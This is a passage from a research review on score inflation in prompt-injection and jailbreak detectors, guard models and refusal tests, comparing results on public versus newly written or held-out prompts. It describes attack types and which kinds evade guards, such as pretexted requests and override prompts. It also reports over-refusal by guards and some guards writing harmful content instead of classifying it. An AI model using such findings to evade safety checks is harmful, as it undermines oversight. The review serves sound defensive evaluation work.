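They also set each detector's cutoff to flag 5% of a curated set of ordinary instructions, then ran it on harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged 12% to 27% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. Similarly, in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, a small judge model with an AUC of 0.929 on two benchmarks left out of its training caught 85% of the harmful answers, but only 30% of the answers it flagged were harmful, because harmful answers were rare in the test.

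Fomin's results also show cutoffs failing to transfer. The best cutoff was 0.01 for some left-out datasets and 0.73 for another. This also affects the AUC of 0.912, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. Pooling means that a malicious prompt scored by one classifier is compared with harmless prompts scored by others. If the classifiers' scales differ, some pairs will be ranked in the wrong order even though each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore come from mismatched scales.

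### The spread between datasets

For the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared accuracy on those sets with accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training:

| Dataset | Content | Source in training | Source left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction, all malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
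| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 40% malicious | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Business emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Instruction overrides, 37% malicious | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 30% malicious | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so this comparison is less exact than the one for AUC. Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, too few to distinguish its gap from zero.

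Six datasets contain only attacks, so accuracy on them is recall, the share of malicious prompts that the classifier catches. With each dataset left out of training in turn, recall was 98.9% on InjecAgent (injections in the output of software tools), 90.8% on AdvBench, 79.4% on Mosscap, 71.4% on LLMail (injections in emails), 55.8% on a set of multilingual jailbreaks and 42.8% on HarmBench. Recall varies too much for the result on one dataset to predict the result on another. It also depends on the language model, and the classifier on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

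The classifier's recall differs by 48 points between AdvBench and HarmBench, the two sets closest to an ordinary refusal test. This gap doesn't measure inflation, because Fomin gives no familiar score for either set. HarmBench may be harder, but two other systems that Fomin ran on the same prompts suggest it isn't very hard. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that supplied the activations, caught 85.8% of the 920 prompts in the two sets when Fomin asked it directly whether each was safe. Even if it caught all 520 AdvBench prompts, it must have caught at least 67% of the 400 from HarmBench. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of the 920, and so at least 94% of HarmBench, but Meta does not release its training data, which may include these prompts.

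So the model could recognise many HarmBench requests that the classifier built on its activations missed. Recall also depends on where the classifier reads the activations. When Fomin moved the reading point from the end of the user's message to the last token before the model's answer, recall rose from 42.8% to 65.0% on HarmBench but fell from 71.4% to 29.1% on LLMail.

Fomin's 95% interval for the AUC of 0.912 is narrow, from 0.911 to 0.915, because it treats the 105,000 prompts as the sample. For predicting accuracy on another dataset, the sample is the 17 datasets. Their accuracies average 80.6% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the average has a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

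### Evidence on the cause

The two classifiers differ only in whether they were trained on the left-out dataset, so training on it must cause most of the gap. It is harder to establish what the classifier learns from that dataset.

The classifier may be learning to recognise the dataset itself. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them is enough to predict the label. Email formatting, for example, points to Enron and therefore to "harmless". Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, against 5.6% for guessing among 18. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once, which people can interpret more easily.

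That result shows that the information is available, and Fomin then checked whether the malicious-prompt classifier relies on it. For each feature $j$, let $w_j$ be its weight in the classifier trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, meaning it lost more than half its weight when one particular dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. These figures depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

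If the shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should raise the score on left-out datasets. It barely changed. On Llama, the average AUC for datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not conclude that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed:

| Remedy | Change in overall score with datasets left out |
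|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier for using information that identifies the dataset | +0.4 points, unstable between runs |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
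| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions lowered the score overall, but the effect varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points on average. The most likely explanation for the drop is that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks.

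Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, offer more direct evidence about what such classifiers learn. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, and accuracy on unseen prompts from the same datasets was above 98%. But probes trained on the Alpaca instructions and either of two malicious sets caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% when the test prompts came from its training datasets, so vocabulary alone is enough to do well on that kind of test.

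Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in the refusals of fine-tuned chat models, but there the scenario mattered more than the wording.

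A broader mix of training data probably helps. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on a single malicious set caught at most 43% of AdvBench, while Fomin's, trained on the other 16 datasets, caught 91%. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 92,000 examples, transferred "relatively well" to other test sets. But more sophisticated classifiers still make many errors on unfamiliar datasets. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares an existing classifier with a new method on 12 transfers from one dataset to another. On average, the existing classifier wrongly flagged 47% of harmless prompts and missed 17% of harmful ones. The new method wrongly flagged 33% and missed 26%, and its average accuracy was only 1.6 points higher. The choice of test source can also change which detector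 looks best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), Akinrele and Gowda found that a simple word-based model did about as well as much larger ones on one of their outside tests.

### Related datasets left in training

Leaving out a dataset tests whether a classifier generalises only if no closely related dataset remains in the training data. Fomin's collection includes data from Gandalf and Mosscap, two games by the company Lakera in which people try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Every prompt in the two datasets is an attack, and Fomin gave them the same system prompt, which tells the model that the password is "LIGHTHOUSE" and that it must never reveal it. A classifier trained on Mosscap could appear to generalise to Gandalf simply by recognising the system prompt. Fomin therefore merged Gandalf's 114 prompts into Mosscap, which is why 18 datasets give 17 rounds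 of testing.

Fomin treated AdvBench and HarmBench as separate datasets, although HarmBench's standard requests are modelled on AdvBench. Fomin also ran a stricter test that left out whole categories of attack, which removed both datasets together. The classifier's accuracy on their prompts fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with both left out. Treating 71.1% as the score for a held-out source would understate the gap for these prompts by about 26 points.

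Some of those 26 points may reflect lost coverage, since the training data no longer included a dataset devoted to plain harmful requests. Coverage mattered less for jailbreaks, where leaving out the whole category instead of one dataset lowered performance by only 1.0 point, and for indirect injections, where it lowered performance by 0.7. The activations for AdvBench and HarmBench are also unusually similar to each other, which fits their common origin.

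Exact copies were a smaller problem in Fomin's data. A search for duplicates across datasets found that 10.5% of prompts appeared in more than one, but all of these were harmless, such as common instructions and email headers. Reworded attacks or attacks built from the same seeds could still connect the datasets.

Holding out a whole dataset can easily leave related data in training. The judge models in *Do Encoders Suffice?* were trained on answers to prompts from 14 sources, and their final test was on JailbreakBench and AILuminate's public prompts, neither of which was among the 14. But AdvBench was, and JailbreakBench borrows prompts from it.

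### Small classifiers trained on Aegis 2.0

In an October 2026 study, Alderete and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Fiddler AI, took the opposite approach, training on a single source and testing on several others. They mainly wanted to compare two fine-tuning methods, so they trained eight versions of a 400-million-parameter classifier, 9 to 15 times each. The comparison across sources was a secondary result, but the repeated runs make it more reliable than most such comparisons.

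The training source was Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's collection of prompts with human safety labels. Its prompts come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, AART and Do-Not-Answer (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025, *AEGIS2.0*). Before training, Alderete and colleagues removed 219 test rows that shared a prompt with the training set and 36 others whose text was missing, leaving 1,709 test rows.

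The overlap would have had little effect on the scores. Of the 219 overlapping rows, 34 had conflicting labels, so a classifier that had memorised every training label would get only about 185 right, or 84%. The trained classifiers scored between 78% and 85% on the cleaned test, so restoring the overlapping rows would add less than a point to the weakest and almost nothing to the best. The cleaned test still holds out individual items rather than whole datasets, so its scores include the advantage from training on the same source.

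The scores of the prompted Ministral 3 8B help to measure that advantage. The first three columns give balanced accuracy, and the last gives the share of harmless but alarming prompts that the models flagged as unsafe:

| | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight trained 400M versions | 78.0–84.6% | 54.5–69.6% | 75.4–86.3% | 27–66% |
| Ministral 3 8B, three ways of asking | 76.8–78.9% | 73.2–77.9% | 78.3–84.0% | 2–3% |

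On Aegis 2.0, every trained version beat the 8B's ordinary one-word answers (76.8%), but only the best version's lead was large enough for the study to confirm. On WildJailbreak, every trained version scored 8 to 23 points below the 8B. Results on ToxicChat were mixed. On OR-Bench, the trained classifiers flagged at least ten times as many harmless prompts as the 8B did. The 8B also caught about 94% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, more than any trained version, so its fewer false alarms were not simply due to leniency.

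The training data may explain some of the false alarms. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,000 extra rows that repeat unsafe prompts, which raises the unsafe share of the training set to 59%. The false alarm rate also varied between runs of the same version, with standard deviations of 9 to 20 points, so one run gives a poor estimate of over-refusal.

### The prompted 8B as a reference model

Ministral is a reference model in the sense that its makers did not fine-tune it to reproduce Aegis 2.0's labels. Its scores give a rough idea of how hard each test is for a capable model. The comparison is clearest in AUC, which removes the choice of cutoff. The trained classifier here is the best of the eight versions:

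| Test prompts | Trained 400M classifier | Prompted 8B | Trained minus prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.927 | 0.862 | +0.065 |
| Forum prompts | 0.822 | 0.807 | +0.015 |
| ToxicChat | 0.925 | 0.951 | −0.026 |
| OR-Bench | 0.918 | 0.994 | −0.076 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.773 | 0.903 | −0.130 |

The trained classifier scores only 0.2 points lower on ToxicChat than on Aegis 2.0, but the 8B scores 8.9 points higher, which suggests that ToxicChat is easier. Subtracting the 8B's gap, as in the inflation formula, raises the estimated inflation from 0.2 to 9.1 points. The same calculation gives 19.5 points for WildJailbreak.

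The trained classifier ranked prompts at least as well as the 8B on only one outside test, the forum prompts, which is also the only one known to overlap with the training data. These prompts come from the "Do Anything Now" study, and about a third of them also appear in Aegis 2.0's training set. The result is consistent with an effect of shared sources, but it is harder to interpret because the forum labels record whether a prompt is a jailbreak template, while the other labels record whether its content is harmful.

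The estimate in balanced accuracy also depends on which version of the classifier is used. Across the eight versions, it ranges from 14.6 to 25.2 points when WildJailbreak is held out and from −0.3 to 7.1 points when ToxicChat is. The two versions that learned to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict had the smallest estimates on both tests. They trained on the same prompts as the others, so the training method affects how much a classifier depends on its source.

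The estimates have weaknesses besides the size difference between the two models. The 8B may have seen the test prompts during pretraining, which would make it a less neutral reference. Aegis 2.0 also has its own definition of unsafe, and its annotators agreed only about 74% of the time when applying it. Classifiers trained on those labels learn the annotators' habits, which the 8B could not do. Part of the trained classifiers' lead on Aegis 2.0 may therefore come from learning the labelling policy, and that part would appear even if every test prompt were new.

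Alderete and colleagues also tested the 400M models before any training. These had the right size and architecture but scored about 50% on almost everything, as guessing would. A model that cannot do the task at all shows no gap, however hard the prompts are, so it is useless as a reference.

### From classifiers to refusals

Both studies test classifiers, so their numbers are not estimates of how much a chat model's refusal rate is inflated. Fomin notes that the feature analysis shows which patterns the classifier detects, not whether the language model would comply or refuse.

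Chat models could learn the same kind of shortcut. Safety training often takes harmful prompts from red-teaming collections and harmless ones from general instruction data, so in those mixtures the source of a prompt also predicts the right response. Experiments by Xue and colleagues show that fine-tuned chat models do pick up refusal cues unrelated to harm. Two lessons about testing also apply to chat models. Removing exact copies leaves most of the advantage from shared sources in place, and when one dataset is held out, a related one left in training can hide much of the gap.

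The size of the effect probably does not carry over to refusal tests. A probe can only reweight a model's existing activations, and it learns what "malicious" means entirely from its training prompts, whereas a chat model also learned about harm in pretraining. When Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B directly about the prompts, it caught 85.8% of the plain harmful requests, while the probe on its activations caught 67.0% at the same rate of false alarms. That is some reason to expect less inflation in refusals, though answering a question about a prompt is not the same as refusing it. Most of Fomin's datasets also contain attacks that refusal tests leave out, such as password games and injected emails.

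AUC has no direct counterpart in a refusal test, because a chat model either refuses or doesn't, and the tester cannot adjust its cutoff. A classifier's recall corresponds most closely to a chat model's refusal rate on harmful prompts, and the share of harmless prompts it flags corresponds most closely to over-refusal. In over-refusal, the Aegis 2.0 classifiers resemble the small Llama models that Gupta and colleagues tuned on WildJailbreak, which also began refusing most harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

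Repeating Fomin's design with a chat model would take 17 rounds of safety training, each run several times to average out randomness, with new answers to generate and judge after each run. Training the model once with and once without one large tuning source and the datasets known to be related to it would cost far less, but would answer a narrower question.

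## Guard models on public and newly written prompts

Developers release guard models as finished products, so outsiders can rarely retrain one without a suspect source, as Fomin did with probes. They can still compare a guard's scores on public prompts and on newly written ones. Richard Young, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, did this with ten guards in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), and the best of them scored 57 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

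### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

The guards came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI, and had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Young gave each guard 1,445 prompts and counted how often it gave the expected verdict, which was "refuse" for harmful prompts and "allow" for harmless ones.

The public part had 1,300 prompts: 700 jailbreaks from two collections, 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and 500 harmless prompts, mostly from ordinary chat conversations. Many of the jailbreaks came from *Do Anything Now* (2024), which studied 1,405 jailbreaks from December 2022 to December 2023. Even the newest of these was almost two years old at the time of the test, so any of the developers could have trained on them.

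The new part had 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. More than half of the harmful ones give a professional pretext. In one, a penetration-testing team asks how to get past multi-factor authentication, and in another, a student writing a thesis asks how ransomware works. Others appeal for sympathy or tell the model to forget its instructions.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concluded that every model did substantially worse on unseen attacks and that contaminated training data may make benchmark scores misleading. Young also concluded that buyers expecting new attacks might prefer a guard with a small drop to one with a high benchmark score.

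### Two kinds of error in one score

Accuracy counts missed harm and false alarms together, and harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 prompts in the public set but only 10 of the 145 in the new one. Labelling every prompt safe would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, so the difference in the share of harmless prompts can alone produce a gap of almost 32 points.

The paper's prompt counts are inconsistent, which has to be resolved before the mix can be corrected. Its table of data sources gives a total of 1,445, but the rows add up to 1,545 because the harmless prompts come to 610 instead of the stated 510. The smaller total fits the table of attack categories, which lists 1,415 prompts and leaves out three categories of new prompts with ten each. It also fits the accuracy figures. LlamaGuard-7B, a community version of Meta's guard, got 99.4% of harmless prompts and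 4.5% of harmful ones right. Its overall accuracy would therefore be 38.0%, the published figure, with 510 harmless prompts and 42.0% with 610.

Those counts and the paper's published rates are enough to estimate the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught in each set, which the paper does not report. The estimate assumes that each guard judged the ten new harmless prompts as accurately as it judged harmless prompts overall. Qwen3Guard-8B judged 33.8% of the 145 new prompts correctly, which is 49, and about 9 of those would be harmless prompts. That leaves 40 of the 135 harmful ones, or 30%. The guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, which is 767, so it would have caught 727 of the 800 public ones, or 91%.

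| Guard | Published gap (points) | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught | Gap on harmful prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 85% | 38% | 47 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% | 39 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% | 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 49% | 23% | 26 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 59% | 50% | 9 |
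| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 33% | 25% | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50% | 48% | 2 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures. The paper's own table of gaps leaves out LlamaGuard-7B, but a chart shows a drop of about 31 points for it. That guard caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts overall, so nearly all of its drop comes from the mix.)

The correction hardly changes the results for the guards at the top of the table, which are about as accurate on harmful public prompts as on harmless ones. But it removes nearly all of the published 26-point gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which let through 97% of harmless prompts and 78% of harmful ones. Most of its correct answers on the public set were on harmless prompts, and the new set had few of those.

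The assumption about the ten harmless prompts has limited influence. Qwen3Guard-8B's gap would be 62 points if it had judged all ten correctly and 53 if it had judged all ten wrongly. Sample size is a bigger concern because, with 135 new harmful prompts, the margin of error on each gap is between 7 and 9 points. The gaps of LlamaGuard-3-1B, LlamaGuard-3-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B therefore can't be distinguished from zero, and the claim that all the models degrade substantially on new attacks is unsupported for those three.

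A small gap is also not a good reason to pick a guard. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B classified only about two thirds of the harmless prompts correctly, compared with roughly nine in ten for the three guards with the largest gaps. Averaging each guard's accuracy on new harmful prompts with its accuracy on harmless ones gives about 57% for the first two and between 60% and 66% for the other three. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also labelled half of the harmful prompts unsafe and 12.5% safe, and gave no verdict on the remaining third or more. Young found that it sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it, in one case by writing a fake news article.

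### Other differences between the two sets

For Qwen3Guard-8B, WildGuard and the larger Granite model, the gap on harmful prompts is still very large. The evidence is only a comparison of two prompt sets, which is the weakest design for finding a cause, and the sets differ in several ways besides their source.

The public and new sets contain different kinds of prompts. Seven eighths of the public harmful prompts are jailbreaks, compared with about 20 of the 135 new ones. Qwen3Guard has a separate category for prompts that try to override a model's instructions (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). ShieldGemma looks for four kinds of harm (sexual content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment), and a template that only orders a chatbot to drop its rules fits none of them. The public set therefore favors guards designed to catch jailbreaks. Much of the drop on the new set may reflect what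 each guard was built to catch rather than who wrote the prompts.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case with the same ambiguity. The widely used detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlaps with public data, and 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall.) The study treats this as evidence of memorisation, but JailbreakBench's prompts are plain requests, so a detector that looks for injected instructions would find none in them, however well it generalised.

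The labels are another difference. Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators on the new prompts, but some of the published examples are hard to call harmful. In one, a customer asks for a refund after the 30-day limit because a grandmother has died. Another asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. A guard that passes these prompts is following its own policy correctly, but the study counts an error. The examples come from two categories with ten prompts each. Dropping both would raise the share of new harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard-8B caught from 30% to at most 35% (40 of 115), so bad labels in those categories cannot explain its gap between public and new prompts. Other categories may also contain doubtful labels.

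A more serious problem is that the study may have misread some of Qwen3Guard's answers. The guard can answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", but the paper's description of its parser mentions only "safe" and "unsafe". Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested the guard on 79,331 texts in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. The 4-billion-parameter version caught 84.0% of unsafe texts when they counted "controversial" as unsafe, and 46.8% when they counted it as safe. A security tester's question about how to bypass a login seems likely to get the "controversial" verdict. If Young's parser read that verdict as anything other than unsafe, part of the 61 points is an artefact of the parsing.

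Harsh and colleagues also found that the same 4B guard caught all of their 103 HarmBench prompts but only 54.5% of their 154 from StrongREJECT. Four other guards caught at least 99% of both, so the StrongREJECT prompts were not hard in themselves. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, scored the 8B version at 0.98 on a five-language version of StrongREJECT, and it would be odd if the two sizes, trained on the same data, differed that much. A difference in set-up seems as likely an explanation as a gap in what the guard had learned, so the result is weaker evidence of a source effect than it first appears.

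The instruction template also affects scores. Young ran five of the guards with seven templates, and ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1 point, so the template doesn't explain its overall score. The template could still affect its score on the new prompts, because they are only a tenth of the total and a shift of about 10 points on them would move the overall figure by 1.

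### What the developers disclose

Blaming shared sources for inflated scores requires some knowledge of what the guards trained on, and little information is available. *TRACE*, a benchmark for guard models (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lists Qwen3Guard's training data as in-house, and that of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma as Anthropic's HH-RLHF plus in-house data. Qwen3Guard's developers disclose that they used more than 1.19 million samples and had language models write many of the prompts from seeds. They don't say where the seeds came from, so any link between the guard's training data and the public jailbreaks is unknown.

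The training recipe in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests another possible cause of a large gap. For each kind of harm, the developers told the prompt-writing model to include keywords from a list, such as "TNT" and "C4" for explosives. They also wrote harmless counterparts to harmful prompts, such as a request to make a cake alongside one to make a bomb, so that the guard would not react to innocent words. This training should make the guard very good at catching explicit requests. Young's prompts mostly avoid explicit words, so the guard could fail on them even if none of its training prompts were related to any test prompt. The gap would then come from a real weakness that a public benchmark had missed, rather than from inflation due to shared sources.

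NVIDIA's guard is the only one with a documented link between its training data and the public set. Oblakov and colleagues note that part of that data comes from Aegis 2.0, whose sources include the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks. The guard still caught only 49% of the harmful public prompts, so the link was not enough to give it a high score. Like the smaller Granite model, it sometimes answered prompts instead of classifying them, which may have lowered its score more than familiarity raised it.

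Young concedes that the study cannot prove contamination, and that the gap could come from a change in the kind of prompt, overfitting to prompt styles or real differences in ability. The results are good evidence that a guard that scores 91% on public prompts can miss most of a new set of prompts, but they do not give a usable estimate of inflation.

### A guard whose makers know its training data

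The people who train a guard can check directly how far its training data overlaps with their tests. Oblakov and colleagues at HiveTraceLab published such an audit in September 2026 along with HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a guard for Russian and English with 0.6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it from Alibaba's Qwen3 on 464,092 examples.

They had tried to prevent the overlap. While assembling the corpus, they compared candidate examples with four of their test sets and removed matches. Their first rule, based on runs of four characters, would have thrown out more than 90% of the candidates, so they replaced it. Some later stages dropped only long exact matches, because a stricter rule removed too many of the harmless Russian examples written to resemble harmful ones. When they scanned the finished corpus, four public or translated benchmarks still overlapped with it:

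| Test | Prompts that overlap with training | Score on the full test | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 0.8229 | 0.8230 |
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | recall 0.999 | changed by less than 0.001 |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | recall 0.806 | 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | (not given here) | F1 changed by at most 0.017 |

In Aegis 2.0, 199 prompts also appeared verbatim in the training data and were removed. Under the most aggressive rule, which removed every prompt that shared half of its word runs with the training data, F1 was 0.809. S-Eval is a public benchmark that wraps harmful requests in ten kinds of attack. All of its overlap was in one kind, whose stock wording also appeared in the training data. Removing that kind took out 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts.

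A fifth of the Aegis prompts overlapped with the training data, and removing the exact copies barely changed the guard's score. This is only limited reassurance. The guard got about 82% of the 1,964 Aegis prompts right, so even if it had classified all 199 copies correctly, removing them would have lowered its accuracy by only about 2 points. The result does suggest that the guard did no better on the copies than on the other prompts. One possible reason is that the training labels came from upstream datasets and may not match those in Aegis 2.0, which itself gives some repeated prompts conflicting labels.

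The other two results are harder to interpret. The guard missed only 4 of 4,417 Russian injections, so its score could hardly fall when the copied prompts were removed. Oblakov and colleagues say this score is not an independent estimate of how the guard generalises. On S-Eval, recall was 99.6% on the overlapping family and 78.4% on the other nine. The guard may have done better on the overlapping family because the wording was familiar or because that family is easier. The paper does not report other guards' scores by family, which would help distinguish these explanations.

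### Deleting copies and changing sources

A developer can delete copies of training prompts from a test to see whether the model gained from having seen them, but whatever the model learned from their source still helps it with the remaining prompts.

HiveTraceLab trained its guard on Do-Not-Answer and the red-teaming conversations in HH-RLHF, and Aegis 2.0 draws on the same two collections. The 1,765 Aegis prompts left after removing exact matches therefore still resemble the guard's training prompts. In the notation used earlier for AILuminate, comparing the scores before and after the removal estimates $m$, the advantage from seeing the exact prompts, but both scores still include $a$, the advantage from shared sources.

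Estimating $a$ requires changing the prompt source in either the test or the training data. HiveTraceLab could change the training data with little compute, since one training run took about five and a half hours on a single graphics processor. It could retrain the guard without the red-teaming conversations, Do-Not-Answer and known related datasets, replace them with the same amount of other safety data, and score the original and retrained versions on Aegis 2.0. Three runs of the released recipe had a standard deviation of about 1 point on that test, so three runs of each version could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 2 points.

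The published tables allow rougher comparisons across sources, such as between the Russian injection set and its English translation, which contain the same 4,417 attacks. The guard caught 99.9% of the Russian attacks, which came from a repository its makers had trained it on, and 88% of the English ones. The 14 other guards in the main comparison averaged about 2 points better in Russian, which suggests that the guard's Russian score is inflated by perhaps 10 points. The closest reference, Qwen3Guard's 0.6B version, has the same size and parent model and did 16 points better in Russian, so comparing against it gives no sign of inflation. The English set is not a held-out source either, because its attacks are translations from the same repository.

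Oblakov and colleagues rank 35 guards by their average score over 19 groups of tests, three of which the team wrote itself. Their own guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, is third with an average of 0.743. Over the 16 public groups alone, it falls 2.8 points to 0.715 and is fifth. The four guards ahead of it on the public groups lost about 1 point on average from the same change. The guard's advantage on its team's own tests is real but small when averaged over all 19 groups, and the comparison can't separate the effect of shared authorship from the effect of using those tests to make decisions during development.

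The same tables suggest a larger effect for another team's guard, YuFeng-XGuard. Its 8B and 0.6B versions both caught 95% of S-Eval's attacks, while no other guard in the main comparison caught more than 80%. On Aegis 2.0 prompts, it was level with several of them. S-Eval and YuFeng-XGuard share five authors, who may have trained the guard on similar attacks or applied the same idea of what counts as harmful to both. The overlap also affects the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, because all its unsafe prompts come from S-Eval. The 8B version came first there on replies and on written reasoning. Without the guard's training data, we can conclude only that S-Eval is a poor independent test of it.

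### A set kept until the end

Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian conversations before development and ran the finished guard on them once. In each conversation, a user attempts a jailbreak or an injection, and the assistant's reply has its own label. The guard missed 9.0% of the harmful requests (95% interval 5.4% to 14.5%). This was no higher than its miss rates on the two sets used during development, which were 11.4% and 20.6%.

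On replies, by contrast, the guard flagged 40 of the 71 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 56.3%. Even the low end of the interval, 44.8%, is well above the rates on the development sets, 4.3% and 19.3%. The guard flagged 22 of the 40 refusals and 18 of the 31 replies that complied harmlessly. Most of the replies continue a role-play that the jailbreak had started, and the guard's makers think this unusual style caused the errors.

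That makes the good result on requests less impressive. The set has no harmless requests to reveal false alarms, and a guard that flags more than half of the safe replies in the same conversations may be catching the attacks partly because of their style. The set also isn't strictly a held-out source, because the same team wrote it and the Russian development sets. The team used it to filter the training data but left it out of the later overlap scan, so it's unknown how much of it remains in the corpus. The team also scored the replies as though a user had typed them, unlike in normal use, but the two formats differed by under 1 point on Aegis 2.0.

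The guard's false-alarm rate also rose on other people's tests. It flagged 1.6% of ordinary requests in its makers' own Russian set but 35.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, where the typical guard in the comparison flagged 10.0%. It flagged 36.7% of harmless English requests from PolyGuard, another public benchmark, where the typical guard flagged 8.9%.

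## Chat models on familiar and independent harmful prompts

There is less evidence on refusal than on classifiers and guard models. No published study seems to have repeated Fomin's experiment for refusals, which would mean training a chat model with and without one source of harmful prompts and testing both copies on other sources. A few 2026 studies tune a model on one source and test it on several, one experiment uses rewordings of a single well-known prompt, and developers report their own tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. The question dates back at least to 2024, when *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, Google DeepMind) found that GPT-4 could refuse a harmful question and still answer naturally worded questions related to it.

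### WildJailbreak and BeaverTails as tuning sources

Gupta and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B on WildJailbreak. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreaks and kept those that worked some of the time. They then trained each model on the half that worked most often, paired with safe answers the same model had given. The models began refusing most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

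*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, such as quizzes and maths, had weakened their refusals. It adds a small side network that reads the model's activations on each prompt and substitutes a refusal when it classifies the prompt as harmful. The side network was trained on about 7,000 BeaverTails prompts and on harmless prompts for the ordinary tasks. It is a filter, closer to Fomin's probes than to a model's own refusals, but the study reports harmful-response rates for the whole system.

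The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The HyperSafe figures are averages over 12 fine-tuned versions.

| Tuning source | Test | Known link to the tuning source | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | WildJailbreak | Same source | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | Six of its eight authors also made WildJailbreak | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| WildJailbreak | ClearHarm | None | 1.1% | 0.1% |
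| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | Same source | 22.4% | 0.1% |
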